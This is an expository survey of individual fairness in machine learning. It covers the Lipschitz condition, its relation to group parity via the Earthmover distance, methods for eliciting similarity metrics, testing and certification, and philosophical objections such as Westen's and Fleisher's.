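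The proof of equality uses linear programming duality. A linear program finds the most biased classifier by maximising the gap between the groups subject to the Lipschitz condition. Its dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value, finds the smallest average distance needed to move S onto T. The limit of 1 on distances matters because probabilities can't exceed 1. If all of S is at a distance of 3 from all of T, the Earthmover distance is 3, but the approval rates can differ by at most 1.

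A small Earthmover distance limits the difference between two rates but not their ratio. In the example, the bank could approve people at x with probability 0.3 and people at y with probability 0. It would then approve 15 per cent of S and nobody in T, which fails the four-fifths rule as badly as possible. Using the relative measure D_∞ prevents this. With the same distance of 0.3, neither group's approval rate can fall below about 85 per cent of the other's, and the largest possible gap is about 7 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues showed that the Earthmover distance is still an upper bound under D_∞ but left the exact limit open.

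The same reasoning extends to other group criteria. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) links the Lipschitz condition and the Earthmover distance to accuracy parity, which requires predictions to be equally accurate for each group.

### When the groups are far apart

In another example from Dwork and colleagues, group S makes up a tenth of the population. The metric divides everyone into two classes, people with weaker credit and people with stronger credit. Members of the same class are very close to one another and very far from the other class. In a population of 1,000, S has 90 members with weaker credit and 10 with stronger credit, while T has 90 and 810. A lender shows a good loan offer to people with stronger credit and a worse one to the rest. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but 90 per cent of T and only 10 per cent of S see the good offer. If the two classes are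 at distance 1, the Earthmover distance between the groups is 0.8, which equals this gap.

Suppose a regulator adds statistical parity to the Lipschitz condition. Let p be the chance of seeing the good offer for people with weaker credit and q the chance for people with stronger credit. Parity requires 0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q, which holds only if p = q. The lender must then give everyone the same chance whatever their credit, which defeats the purpose of classifying them.

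Without parity, a lender hostile to S can replace the poor offer with an insulting message designed to drive customers away. The lender then loses 90 per cent of S and only 10 per cent of T. The Lipschitz condition permits this because the metric puts the people who see the insult far from those who don't. This is the fourth practice in the catalogue, and Dwork and colleagues concede that their condition may fail to prevent it when the groups are far apart.

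A rule that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies both kinds of fairness, so Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) go too far in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* when they conclude from the theorem that two groups with very different features cannot have both. The conflict appears when the rule also has to be useful. Xu and Strohmer proved that, under mild assumptions, if a model's predictions do not already satisfy parity, the most accurate way to make them satisfy it breaks the Lipschitz condition. Multiplying all the distances by a constant, however large, does not prevent this.

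Their example of college admissions shows why. A college predicts applicants' final grades, and the most accurate correction averages the predictions for men and women at the same rank within their own sex. If the college predicts grades 0.4 points higher for men than for women at every rank, the correction lowers every man's prediction by 0.2 and raises every woman's by 0.2. A man and a woman who both had predictions of 3.4 now have predictions of 3.2 and 3.6, respectively. The rule still treats similar people similarly if "similar" means holding the same rank within one's own group, which Xu and Strohmer call relative similarity. But the Lipschitz condition, with a metric that ignores sex, compares people across the whole population.

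In *Group vs. Individual Algorithmic Fairness*, Zhou (2022) observed the conflict in experiments. In one, Zhou used records of American adults to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and gradually altered the data to make men and women harder to tell apart. As the gap between the sexes closed, similar people received consistent predictions less often. In simulated populations of 20,000, forcing parity reduced individual fairness more when the Earthmover distance between the groups was large, particularly when the groups differed in their averages rather than their spread.

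### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues proposed a compromise for cases in which society wants parity between groups that are far apart. They call it fair affirmative action. It enforces parity, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between the groups. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each member of S a probability of having each member of T as her stand-in. Similar members of S must have similar probabilities, and the stand-ins must cover T evenly, up to a small error ε. Among the assignments that meet these conditions, choose the one with the smallest average distance between people and their stand-ins.
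2. Add the vendor's losses for members of S to its losses for their stand-ins, weighted by these probabilities.
3. Solve the fairness linear program for T alone, using the new losses.
4. Treat members of T as the solution prescribes. For each member of S, draw a stand-in and give her the stand-in's chances.

In the lending example, 90 per cent of T has stronger credit, so 90 per cent of the stand-ins must have it too. The 10 members of S with stronger credit get stand-ins like themselves. The other 90 are alike, so each has an 8/9 chance of getting a stand-in with stronger credit. If the lender still shows the good offer only to members of T with stronger credit, the chances of seeing it are as follows.

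| Rule | S, weaker credit (90) | S, stronger credit (10) | T, weaker credit (90) | T, stronger credit (810) | Average for S | Average for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lipschitz condition and parity | p | p | p | p | p | p |
| Fair affirmative action | 0.89 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The 90 members of T with weaker credit never see the good offer, while members of S with the same credit see it 89 per cent of the time. Dwork and colleagues proved a limit on such violations of individual fairness. For each member of S, the violation is the largest amount by which the difference between her treatment and that of anyone in T exceeds the distance between the two people. The average violation is at most the average distance between members of S and their stand-ins. In this example, both averages are 0.8, so the guarantee allows a great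 deal of unequal treatment when the groups are very far apart.

The stand-ins prevent a self-fulfilling prophecy by tying the strongest members of S to the strongest members of T. The lender could set up such a prophecy under a simpler method that imposed parity and dropped every comparison between S and T. It could show the good offer to the 90 members of S with weaker credit and withhold it from the 10 with stronger credit, while still reaching 90 per cent of S and satisfying the Lipschitz condition within the group.

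A regulator can also leave out the second step, so the vendor has no say in how the procedure treats S. Dwork and colleagues thought this suitable for a vendor that knows little about S. They left open how to handle several protected groups that overlap.

They also suggested changing the metric instead of relaxing the condition. If unequal access to resources has kept members of S from developing their potential, the original metric may understate how similar the strongest people in S are to the strongest in T. The new metric would be the one closest to the original that makes the Earthmover distance between the groups small. The ordinary Lipschitz condition would then give approximate parity without being relaxed.

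### Is the conflict only apparent?

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness do not rest on conflicting principles. The apparent conflict comes from disagreement about why groups differ, and each explanation can be matched with both an individual measure and a group measure. Suppose a college finds that applicants from group A have lower SAT scores than applicants from group B. If it attributes the gap to unjust social structures, it can require statistical parity, a group measure, or adjust the similarity metric so that an applicant from A with 1500 points counts as similar to one from B with 1600. If it attributes the gap to personal choices, it can use the raw scores as its metric or require equal calibration, a group measure under which a given prediction must be equally reliable for both groups.

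Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness alone treats people as individuals. A model that satisfies it still bases its decision about each applicant on what happened to earlier applicants with the same features, so in effect it sorts people into very small groups.

The Earthmover theorem supports the main argument in one important case. Let the distance between two applicants be their difference in points divided by 1,000, and suppose group A's scores have the same distribution as group B's, but 100 points lower. With raw scores, the Earthmover distance is 0.1, so a rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition can produce admission rates that differ by up to 10 percentage points. If the college adds 100 points to every score in A, the distance is 0 and every such rule also satisfies parity. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016)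 had already formalized the belief behind this adjustment as the "we're all equal" assumption, which holds that the Earthmover distance between groups is small when measured by the qualities that matter rather than the scores that stand in for them.

Adding points works this well only if the two distributions have the same shape. Suppose everyone in A scores 1200, while half of B scores 1200 and half 1400. The averages again differ by 100 points, and the Earthmover distance is 0.1. After the college adds 100 points to each score in A, everyone in A has 1300, 100 points away from everyone in B, so the distance is still 0.1. If the college never favours a lower adjusted score over a higher one, the largest possible gap in admission rates falls from 10 to 5 percentage points.

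Binns concedes that a metric based on raw scores conflicts with statistical parity, and attributes the conflict to the opposite beliefs behind them. However, people can want parity without believing that the groups are equally qualified. In the lending example, everyone might accept that the metric measures creditworthiness correctly and still want parity, because it stops a hostile lender from driving away nearly all of S. Friedler and colleagues also allow for people who think that the groups differ but want a college to treat them as if they didn't. People with these views face a real conflict between the two kinds of fairness. A college may also believe that injustice explains only part of the difference in scores. For such intermediate views, *Matching Code and Law* (2017) offers an algorithm that lets a decision-maker choose any point between particular individual and group criteria.

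Researchers still disagree about whether individual and group fairness conflict. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as often mathematically incompatible and considers neither sufficient alone. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) treats them as complementary, and *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) agrees with Binns that the conflict disappears for someone who believes the groups should be equal. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the metric is fixed. If it is, the Earthmover distance between the groups limits how much parity individual fairness can guarantee, whatever principles one holds. Binns's solution is to choose a different metric. An applicant from B who scores 1550 and loses a place to someone from A with 1500 may still feel wronged, but under the new metric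 he has to object to the size of the 100-point adjustment.

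## Where can the similarity metric come from?

Every guarantee so far has taken the similarity metric as given. Dwork and colleagues called the availability of a metric "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. Ideally, the metric for a task would capture the truth about which people are similar, but they expected that in practice it would be society's current best approximation. They said that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could supply the metric, and that it should stay public and open to discussion so that people could keep refining it.

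Dwork and colleagues pointed out that many institutions already use metrics. A lender with credit scores can take the difference between two applicants' scores as the distance between them, and some colleges similarly combine test scores and grades. The researchers wanted institutions to publish these metrics. They also mentioned AALIM, a medical project that searches heart scans and physicians' reports for patients similar to the one a doctor is treating, although it did not yet produce the distances they needed.

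An existing metric may be a poor one. Kim and colleagues warn that credit scores may reflect past discrimination. If a regulator adopted these scores as the metric, lenders could keep treating people differently because of that discrimination and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

Where no usable score exists, somebody has to build the metric. Dwork and colleagues thought that machine learning could measure distances within one group, but that comparing people from different groups might take human insight. They suggested building a metric for the majority first, then matching each minority member to a majority member she resembles. In the earlier hiring example, a minority engineering student would be assigned the same distances to other people as an equally talented finance student.

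Human judgments are expensive, so Dwork and colleagues asked how many pairs an expert panel would have to judge before a computer could estimate every distance to within a given factor. A thousand applicants form almost 500,000 pairs, too many to judge one by one. The task becomes easier if some fraction of the estimates may be completely wrong, but they left the question open. Most later proposals either require people to answer only an easier question or provide a weaker guarantee.

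### Comparisons by an arbiter

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies on a single human arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the task well and can recognise who is similar to whom, but doesn't have to explain how. It is fairly easy for the arbiter to answer a comparison such as "is applicant A closer to B or to C?" Stating the distance between A and B as a number is hard, because few people can produce many such numbers without contradicting themselves. Ilvento's method therefore uses many comparisons and few numbers.

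The method also depends on an asymmetry in the Lipschitz condition. If a bank's estimates of the distances are too large, it may treat similar people too differently. If they are too small, it only treats people more alike than it has to, which costs it money but is still fair. Ilvento therefore looks for estimates that never exceed the true distance by more than a small error ε. The procedure has three steps:

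1. Pick one person r as a representative, and use the arbiter's comparisons to sort everyone else by distance from r. Sorting 1,000 people takes about 10,000 comparisons.
2. Ask for the numerical distances from r to the first and last people in the list. If the two numbers differ by more than ε, split the list in half and repeat the step for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that stretch the first person's distance.
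3. Estimate the distance between any two people x and y as |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

By the triangle inequality, the difference in step 3 can't exceed the true distance, except by the error from rounding in step 2. For a fixed ε, the number of numerical answers grows logarithmically with the number of people.

In the earlier lending example, applicant A is 0.1 from B and 0.5 from C. With A as the representative, the estimate for B and C is 0.4, which is their true distance. But if two applicants are each 0.3 from the representative, the estimate is 0, although they could be as much as 0.6 apart. The bank would then have to give them the same chance of a loan even if one was much more likely to repay.

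Using more representatives reduces this problem. Each gives an estimate of the distance between two people, and the bank can safely use the largest. If everyone is within 0.05 of some representative, the largest estimate is at most 0.1 too low, apart from rounding. Ilvento showed that a reasonably small random set of representatives works well if enough people have many close neighbours. To cover people the arbiter has never seen, the method must also assume that a computer can learn to predict whether a new person is within a given distance of a representative.

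The main results also assume that there is one arbiter, or that all arbiters agree, and that her judgements never change or contradict each other. A relaxed version allows her numbers to be slightly off and lets her declare a comparison too close to call. The method makes good use of her judgement but doesn't help find someone whose judgement everybody accepts.

### An auditor who only objects

The human judge has an easier job in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018). This auditor recognises unfair treatment when she sees it, but can't state distances between individuals or say how serious a violation is.

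Gillen and colleagues set this up as a bandit problem. In each round, k applicants arrive and the bank sees m features of each, such as income and years of employment. The bank gives each applicant a probability of receiving the round's only loan, then draws the recipient at random using those probabilities. The auditor then reports every pair whose probabilities differ by more than the distance between the two applicants. The bank has to use the loan results to learn which applicants are profitable, and the auditor's reports to learn how similar the auditor considers applicants to be.

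Objections contain little information, so Gillen and colleagues had to restrict the form of the metric. They assumed a Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, y) = ‖Ax − Ay‖

Here x and y are the two applicants' lists of features, and A is an unknown matrix that reweights and combines the features before one measures the straight-line distance. For example, A might give postcode no weight and a missed payment ten times the weight of a year of employment. They also assumed that an applicant's expected profit is a weighted sum of her features, with unknown weights.

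Under these assumptions, their algorithm violates the condition by more than ε in at most k²m² log(m/ε) rounds, up to a constant factor, however long the bank keeps lending. Its regret over T rounds eventually grows like √T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Both results hold at once only if ε shrinks like 1/T, which makes the number of violations grow with the logarithm of T. The guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the applicants.

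The regret is relative to the best policy that satisfies the metric, so it leaves out any profit the bank gives up by being fair. The factor k²m² can also be large. With 10 applicants per round and 5 features, it is 2,500 rounds before multiplying by the logarithm and the constant, and the bank may treat a real applicant unfairly in each of those rounds. The auditor also has to examine every round.

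Later work made the auditor's task easier and weakened the assumptions. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020), the auditor reports only one violating pair per round. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) replaces her with a panel, arguing that every auditor has implicit biases and that the people affected may not agree to trust any one of them. Each auditor's distance measure only has to be non-negative and symmetric, so it needn't satisfy the triangle inequality or take the Mahalanobis form. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) gives a general scheme for combining the panel's reports. A panel reduces the problem of individual bias, but someone still has to decide how many objections count as a violation.

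Another way to avoid asking for a metric is to measure similarity by the expected reward of each choice. The Pennsylvania group had already tried this in 2016, but this approach rules out any idea of fairness that differs from the bank's own measure of merit.

### Asking people which cases are alike

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) proposed showing pairs of people, A and B, to those with a stake in the decision, instead of learning a metric. For each pair, a stakeholder can require that A and B get the same treatment, that A do at least as well as B, that B do at least as well as A, or nothing. A metric can't express the one-sided requirements, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. Stakeholders may also contradict one another or themselves.

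An algorithm then searches for the most accurate randomised classifier that respects these answers. It lets the probabilities in a pair depart from what a stakeholder asked for by up to a set amount, and it limits the average violation beyond that amount. Jung and colleagues proved that if a classifier respects stakeholders' answers about a large enough sample of people, it will do about equally well on the answers they would give about new people.

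They tried a simpler form of the question on 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS records and said whether the two in each pair should receive equal predictions of reoffending. The students saw age, race, sex and criminal history, but not whether the defendants had in fact reoffended. Together they asked for 1,432 constraints, which the algorithm first enforced separately for each student.

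Without constraints, the best model was wrong about 32 per cent of the time, and the strictest constraints raised this to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The trade-off between accuracy and fairness varied greatly between students. For some, a small loss of accuracy removed most of the unfairness, while for others accuracy fell in proportion to each reduction in unfairness. The number of constraints a student had chosen explained only part of this variation, and which pairs they had picked mattered more. When predictions within a pair could differ by up to 0.3, error rates for students with about 16 constraints varied by nearly 8 percentage points.

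Jung and colleagues also treated all 43 students as a single panel. The algorithm could then match the accuracy of the unconstrained model while violating about a quarter of the constraints. Those are the constraints that would have changed the model's predictions, so a court that ignores them gets the model it would have used anyway. The students weren't defendants or judges, and Jung and colleagues warned against using the results to change COMPAS.

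In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), 20 respondents rated 200 defendants from the same records one at a time, on a five-point scale of how likely they were to reoffend, so no one had to judge pairs. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) starts from the view that a human judge can hardly make a fair comparison between defendants of different races. It ranks the members of each racial group by their COMPAS scores and treats people at the same rank as similar, much like the relative similarity of Xu and Strohmer. This makes comparison between groups possible, but only by assuming that equal ranks mean equal cases. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) still described the literature on learning fair metrics as scarce, and named Ilvento's paper as the most relevant earlier work.

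### Tolerances and changing standards

A metric combines a judgement of which people are similar with a judgement of how differently a classifier may treat them. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) asks annotators for the two separately. In the first of two studies, ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of African-American defendants from the COMPAS records, and ten judged 500 pairs of white defendants. The profiles didn't mention race. The annotators agreed moderately well, with scores of 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 complete agreement. Shah then fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the majority's answers for each population.

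In the second study, 30 black and 30 white respondents each saw 200 pairs of similar defendants with different risk scores and said whether each difference was acceptable. The black respondents judged pairs from the African-American population and accepted 42 per cent of the differences, while the white respondents judged pairs from the white population and accepted 50 per cent. Both panels were strict. The typical black respondent was as likely to accept as to reject a difference of about 4 percentage points, and the typical white respondent a difference of about 6. With only 30 people in each panel, the difference between the panels may be due to chance, and Shah does not conclude that the two populations differ.

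Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to remain open to revision, and Shah also works out how far a revision forces scores to move. Suppose four applicants have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the old standard allows a gap of at most 1/3 between adjacent applicants. A new standard allows only 1/6 between the first two and between the last two. The bank can meet the new standard by moving every score by 1/12, but the gap between the middle two then grows to 1/2, which violates the old standard. To satisfy both standards, it has to move at least one score by at least 1/6.

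The bank has to change scores even more if it must act before it knows the new standard. Suppose the tighter limit might apply either to the two outer pairs or to the middle pair. Scores that satisfy both possibilities require a change of 1/4, three times what either would require on its own. With n people, this uncertainty can multiply the necessary change by up to n − 1. A bank that expects a new metric therefore has good reason to find out which pairs it will cover before changing anybody's score. In Shah's worst case, a fixed number of questions about similarity is enough to identify those pairs, however many people there are. Estimating the tolerance closely enough to keep the changes near their minimum takes a number of answers that grows with n².

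### Settling for most pairs or for averages

Even a perfect metric leaves the problem that a bank learns from a sample of people and then makes decisions about others. A classifier can satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair in the sample and violate it for pairs the bank hasn't seen. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, assume that the metric is fully known and allow a small fraction β of all pairs to violate the condition:

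P( |h(x) − h(y)| > d(x, y) + τ ) ≤ β

Here x and y are two people drawn at random from the population, h gives each person's probability of approval, and τ is a small slack.

Unlike the original condition, this one carries over from a sample to the population. Rothblum and Yona proved that if a classifier satisfies it on a large enough random sample, then with high probability it nearly satisfies the condition for everyone, including a bank's new applicants. To halve the permitted difference in β between the sample and the population, the bank needs four times as many people in its sample.

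The relaxation also makes learning easier. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rothblum and Yona constructed a task for which a simple, perfectly fair and perfectly accurate classifier exists, but any efficient learner required to be perfectly fair can do little better than guess. An efficient learner can succeed at this task if a few pairs are allowed to violate the fairness condition. They also gave efficient algorithms that learn linear and logistic predictors with accuracy close to or better than that of the best perfectly fair predictor of the same type.

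But the guarantee no longer covers any particular person. In a population of 1,000 with β = 0.01, almost 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs may violate the condition. Any five people belong to 4,985 pairs, so a bank could treat five people differently from everybody similar to them and still comply. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that single individuals and very small groups get no protection. The guarantee does protect groups that make up much more than a fraction β of the population, and nobody has to list them in advance.

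Kim and colleagues weaken the condition differently, because they assume that nobody knows the whole metric. Experts estimate the distance for a random sample of pairs, and the estimates only have to be right on average. The classifier f then has to be fair on average within each of many sets of pairs:

average of |f(x) − f(y)| over the pairs in S ≤ average of d(x, y) over the pairs in S + τ, for every set S in a collection C

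If every set contained a single pair, this would be the original condition with slack τ. If C contained only a few broad comparisons, such as all pairs with one member from each of two races, the condition would be very weak. If one group has much better credit than the other on average, the average distance between them is large. A bank could then satisfy the condition while treating unqualified members of the first group better than qualified members of the second.

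Kim and colleagues therefore want C to contain a huge number of overlapping sets, such as every set that a few yes-or-no questions can define. The number of distance estimates they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million roughly doubles it. It also grows in proportion to 1/(s·τ²), where s is the share of all sampled pairs that fall into the smallest set. The method requires no assumption about the form of the metric, and it can correct an existing model's predictions without that model's training data.

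The protection for individual pairs is still loose. If the average distance in some set is 0.02 and τ is 0.03, the average difference in predictions is at most 0.05. The predictions then differ by no more than 0.1 for at least half of the pairs in the set, but for 90 per cent of the pairs the guaranteed limit is 0.5, a quarter of the range when predictions run from −1 to 1. The remaining 10 per cent have no such guarantee. A person in a set too small or too complicated to be in C may have no protection at all.

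### Testing a classifier

A metric can be used to check any classifier, including one that wasn't designed to be fair. Dwork and colleagues noted that an outsider could do this, even with data that the classifier doesn't have. The most direct test is to look for pairs of individuals that violate the Lipschitz condition.

Many researchers use a cheaper measure, the consistency score, which *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) traces to a 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues. It compares the prediction ŷ for each of n people with the average prediction for that person's k nearest neighbours:

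consistency = 1 − (1/n) · Σ |ŷ_i − average of ŷ over the k nearest neighbours of i|

A score of 1 means that each person's prediction equals the average prediction of their neighbours. AIF360, a widely used software toolkit for fairness, uses five neighbours by default.

The score can hide serious unfairness to one person. Suppose a bank approves 999 of 1,000 applicants and refuses one, whose five nearest neighbours were all approved. She adds 1 to the sum. If she is also one of the five nearest neighbours of five other people, each of them adds 0.2. The sum is then 2, so the consistency score is 0.998. According to *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), Waller and colleagues (2025) criticised the score because averaging can hide such unfairness and because the result is sensitive to the choice of metric.

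The second problem may be worse, because many users never choose a metric for the task and instead use the ordinary distance between lists of features, which depends on the units. Income in dollars will outweigh the number of missed payments, and changing it to thousands of dollars can give an applicant different neighbours. The formula also ignores how near the nearest neighbours are, so it compares an applicant who has an unusual record with people who aren't much like her.

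Waller and colleagues proposed additional measures that use a threshold for consistency. Zhao and Ng applied these to their own training method. On census records of American adults, enforcing local consistency more strongly generally raised both the old score and the new ones, with little effect on accuracy over much of the range. On the COMPAS records, the scores rose more sharply, but the predictions got clearly worse.

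A bank can also pass a pairwise test without changing any of its decisions. Shah took a model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS records and moved all its scores towards 0.5, which shrank the differences between them to a tenth of their size. A score of 0.9 became 0.54, and a score of 0.2 became 0.47. The share of violations fell from 22 per cent to zero. But every score stayed on the same side of 0.5, so a court that uses 0.5 as its cut-off would make the same decisions, and the accuracy remained at 68 per cent. Only measures that evaluate the scores as probabilities got worse. The test is meaningful if the scores are the probabilities with which each outcome is actually assigned, as in the framework of Dwork and colleagues. If a fixed cut-off turns the scores into decisions, one has to test the decisions.

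Few real classifiers will satisfy individual fairness for every pair of people, so a regulator may have to choose between several that are all somewhat unfair. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to compare them. These measures can show how harm is distributed among groups while keeping the evidence of harm to each individual, which that person could use to challenge a decision.

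Applicants may also change their behaviour once they know the rule. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, consider a version of individual fairness in which any two people within a certain distance of each other must get the same decision. An applicant can then get approved by making her record similar enough to an approved applicant's, for instance by temporarily inflating her reported income. Their method simulates this imitation during training, and in their experiments it kept decisions more consistent after applicants adjusted their records. The public metric that Dwork and colleagues wanted would make imitation easier, because applicants could calculate how close they had to get.

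Tests on a sample can't prove that a classifier is fair for every possible applicant. A certificate is a mathematical proof that it is, but it is hard to obtain for a neural network that is already trained. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) cites an earlier study that tried to verify 25 classifiers and verified none. That study found counterexamples for 19 and reached no answer for the other 6.

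Zhang and Sun therefore make fairness part of the training. They begin with a network that a verifier can prove fair, which is easy before the network has learned anything. A network with all its weights set to zero would be fair, because it would give everyone the same answer, but it could hardly learn, so they use very small random weights and check the result. Each training step then uses randomised response, a technique from survey research that protects sensitive answers by randomly changing some of them. Zhang and Sun prove that these steps preserve fairness, so the finished network needs no further verification. In their experiments, the networks were accurate, and training was much faster than with an alternative that runs a verifier throughout.

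The certificate covers a much narrower kind of fairness than the Lipschitz condition. It guarantees that two people get the same prediction if they differ only in sensitive attributes such as race or sex. This avoids the need for a metric, but it doesn't guarantee similar predictions for two applicants of the same race and sex whose incomes differ by one dollar. A network that never receives the sensitive attributes satisfies the definition automatically, even if it infers race from postcode. Dwork and colleagues rejected this "fairness through blindness". Ruling it out would again require a metric that specifies when people with different postcodes are alike.

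## Does choosing the metric already decide what is fair?

Suppose a regulator could publish the distance between any two loan applicants. Some lawyers and philosophers would say that the regulator has then made every decision that matters, and that the principle of treating similar people similarly adds nothing. This objection is older than the mathematical condition for individual fairness.

### Westen's argument

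The legal scholar Peter Westen raised the objection in "The Empty Idea of Equality", a 1982 article in the Harvard Law Review. Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, sets out his argument before criticising it. It has four steps:

1. No two people are alike in every respect. If "alike" meant this, the principle of treating likes alike would apply to nobody.
2. Any two people are alike in some respect. If "alike" meant this, the principle would require the same treatment for everybody.
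3. "Alike" must therefore mean morally alike in a certain respect. No fact of nature can establish this. It takes a moral standard that specifies how to treat people with certain characteristics.
4. Once we have such a standard, everyone who meets it should get the treatment it specifies. Equal treatment follows automatically, so the principle of equality adds nothing.

For example, suppose the standard is that a bank must lend to anyone who has a steady income and has never missed a payment. If two applicants meet it and the bank refuses one, she can complain, without mentioning the other applicant, that the bank broke the standard. Westen wanted to banish equality from moral and legal argument because it distorts the decisions of people who forget that it depends on other standards.

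Burton replied that standards are just as empty. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, but its words don't settle whether a citizen may hang the state's governor in effigy. A court has to decide whether this is more like making a speech against the governor or more like hanging a person, so it is treating like cases alike, which Westen wanted to give up. The bank has the same problem when a freelancer claims her income is "steady". Burton rejected Westen's method because it would banish rules as well as equality and make legal argument impossible. This is a good reason to keep comparing cases, but it doesn't establish which similarities should count.

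Another reason that part of Westen's argument doesn't apply to the Lipschitz condition is that step 4 assumes a standard that specifies what each person should get, and a similarity metric doesn't specify this. If applicants A and B are 0.1 apart, a bank may approve them with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, or of 0.9 and 0.8. A probability of 0.5 for A is acceptable if B has 0.4 but not if B has 0.2, so no rule about single applicants could replace the comparison. Westen could still answer that "the chances of A and B may differ by at most 0.1" is itself a rule, and that talk of treating similar people similarly adds nothing to it. The important question would then be who chose 0.1 and why.

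### Rejecting everybody

Because the metric doesn't specify what anyone should get, the condition can be too easy to satisfy. Suppose a college rejects every applicant. Any two applicants then have the same chance of admission, zero, so

D(M(x), M(y)) = 0 ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair. This holds under every possible metric, because a distance can't be negative. Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, uses this case to argue that similar treatment is not sufficient for fairness, since applicants who could have succeeded at the college can rightly complain. In another of Fleisher's cases, the makers of a program that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between the scores stay the same, but every defendant now looks more dangerous.

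The condition also does not depend on which outcome is better. If a bank reversed all its probabilities, so that an applicant with a 0.9 chance of a loan had a 0.1 chance instead, the gap between any two applicants' chances would stay the same size. A bank that favours the people least likely to repay can therefore satisfy the condition just as well as one that favours those most likely to.

The rejected applicants' complaint is what Tang and colleagues call noncomparative. Ben-David and colleagues argue that notions of fairness should be based on comparisons. On this view, a college that rejects everybody may be acting wrongly but not unfairly. Fleisher disagrees, partly because we wouldn't correct an applicant who called her rejection unfair. Fleisher adds that even if "unfair" is the wrong word here, a definition of fairness that permits plainly wrong decisions is less useful for making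 algorithms ethical.

Friedler and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a procedure to be "rich", meaning that each possible outcome must go to at least one person. But even with this requirement added to the Lipschitz condition, a college can admit one applicant whom the metric puts far from everyone else and reject the rest. In Dwork and colleagues' framework, the loss function gives some protection, because a college that wants students will not choose to reject them all. That protection depends on the decision-maker's incentives. In the earlier lending example, the bank did best under the relative measure by lending to nobody, even though a loan to A would have been profitable.

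Defenders can reply that the condition is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. This answers the example of rejecting everybody, because a regulator can add another requirement, such as a minimum approval rate for qualified applicants. Fleisher similarly concludes that a clear violation is evidence of unfairness, while satisfying the condition is some evidence of fairness, which other findings can override. But defenders who give this reply can no longer prefer the condition to group measures because it defines fairness.

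Treating like cases alike may not always be necessary for fairness either. Fleisher cites B. Johnson and Jordan (2018), who formalised this rule using a distance and found that it forbids sharp limits, such as a minimum driving age. Someone who reaches that age tomorrow is nearly identical to someone who reached it today, but few people think it unfair that only one of them may drive. Randomisation would smooth the cut-off, but few people would want driving licences to be allocated by lottery.

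### The judgements behind the numbers

Rejecting everybody satisfies the condition under every metric, and every decision rule satisfies it under some metric. Suppose a bank approves men with probability 0.8 and women with probability 0.3, regardless of their credit records. If the metric puts every man 0.5 away from every woman, and people of the same sex at distance 0, the bank complies. Any rule complies if we define the distance between two people as the difference in how the rule treats them. The condition can therefore exclude a rule only after somebody has made a moral argument against the metrics that would permit it.

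Fleisher makes this point with two universities whose algorithms learn from past admissions. The first wants students who will graduate, get high grades and find jobs. Its algorithm learns to prefer white applicants to equally qualified black ones, which makes its predictions more accurate because racism at the university and among employers holds black students back. The second university adds points to black applicants' SAT scores, because the test may be biased and they have typically had less access to test preparation. It regards a white applicant with a score of 1400 and a black applicant with 1250 as similar. Each university can produce a metric that its decisions satisfy, and each can claim that race is relevant to its task. Fleisher considers the first university clearly worse, as most readers probably will, but we can't explain why by appealing to similarity.

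Westen's objection therefore applies to the metric. To measure similarity, one must first judge which differences a decision-maker may fairly consider. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness can't define fairness without circularity. A metric made for another purpose may not contain the necessary judgements. For instance, Fleisher doubts that AALIM, a heart-disease project that Dwork and colleagues suggested as a starting point, would supply them.

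A metric can still help combine moral judgements and apply them to new cases, a reply Fleisher finds promising. If a panel puts A at 0.1 from B, and B at 0.1 from C, then by the triangle inequality A and C can be at most 0.2 apart, even if nobody on the panel compared them. The condition can then show that a bank is treating A and C too differently. This answers the charge that individual fairness gives no guidance at all, but the metric doesn't help the panel make its first judgements.

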